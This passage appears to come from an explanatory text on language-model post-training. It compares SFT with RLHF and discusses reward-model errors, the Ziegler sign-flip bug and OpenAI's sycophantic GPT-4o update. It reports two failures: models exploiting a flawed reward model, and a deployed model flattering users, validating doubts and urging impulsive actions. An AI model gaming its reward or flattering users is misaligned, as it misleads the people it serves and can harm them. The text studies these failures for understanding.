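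The result of comparing an SFT model with its successor also depends on the starting SFT model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Training for more passes over the same demonstrations often raised the SFT score but reduced how much reinforcement learning could add. With one Qwen3 model, SFT greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning but either had no effect on the score afterward or lowered it.

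Pass@$k$ for a large $k$ and the imitation loss on held-out examples, both measured after SFT, predicted the final result better. The held-out loss rose sharply in models that had trained for too long. An overtrained model may answer well at the first attempt but have lost the variety that reinforcement learning relies on. The same reinforcement learning algorithm with the same rewards can therefore appear to help a lot or a little, depending on how the developer ran SFT.

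Clean comparisons may also become rarer. Jiang and colleagues surveyed applied work from 2023 to 2025 and found that developers were increasingly combining the two methods. Some newer methods apply both losses in the same step, or switch between them depending on how well the model is doing. A model trained this way has no purely supervised version to compare it with.

### When the judge is wrong

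If comparisons give a model information about bad outputs, mistakes in that information should make bad outputs more common. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen gradually when they trained a series of models against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries better at first, then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

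The reward model's flaws were mostly subtle. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the figure fell to 62.6 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for people. Such a bias toward longer summaries does little harm when a developer uses the model to rank two existing summaries. But reinforcement learning searches for the outputs that score highest, so it finds ones that the reward model overrates.

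*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained to continue texts in a positive tone. Reversing the reward would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output", with the model staying close to natural language while it learned to write in the most negative tone it could.

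The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows what such a reversal does. With the sign of the reward changed, the optimum becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the target that RePULSe deliberately sets for its second model. In the four-response example, with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the confident error rises from 30 percent to 92 percent. The correct answer falls to about 2 percent and the valid paraphrase to about 1 percent.

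Reversing the sign of an imitation loss would instead lower the probability of the demonstrated answer. Under a KL penalty, the other three responses would keep their old proportions, with two paraphrases for every three errors. The reversed loss would not single out the error, because a demonstration doesn't identify it. The accident is an unusually direct illustration that a reward, unlike a demonstration, identifies bad outputs, so the same algorithm can steer a model equally well towards them or away from them.

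OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable and says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

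The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is a clear negative signal, and OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank or a flattering reply to a user's poor business plan. The frank reply scores 1 point higher on the main reward, but the flattering one scores 1.5 points higher on users' feedback. The total reward is a weighted average of the two, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

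| Weight of users' feedback | Advantage of the frank reply | Flattering replies per frank reply at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 2.7 |

At a weight of 20 percent, the total reward is still higher for frank replies, but the ratio of flattering to frank replies is about seven times what it was under the main reward alone. Bad outputs can become more common even when the judge doesn't prefer them, as long as it penalises them less than before.

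GPT-4o before and after the update is another comparison of whole models, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's explanation is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed only that reward.

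Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, which persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault that the reward encouraged.
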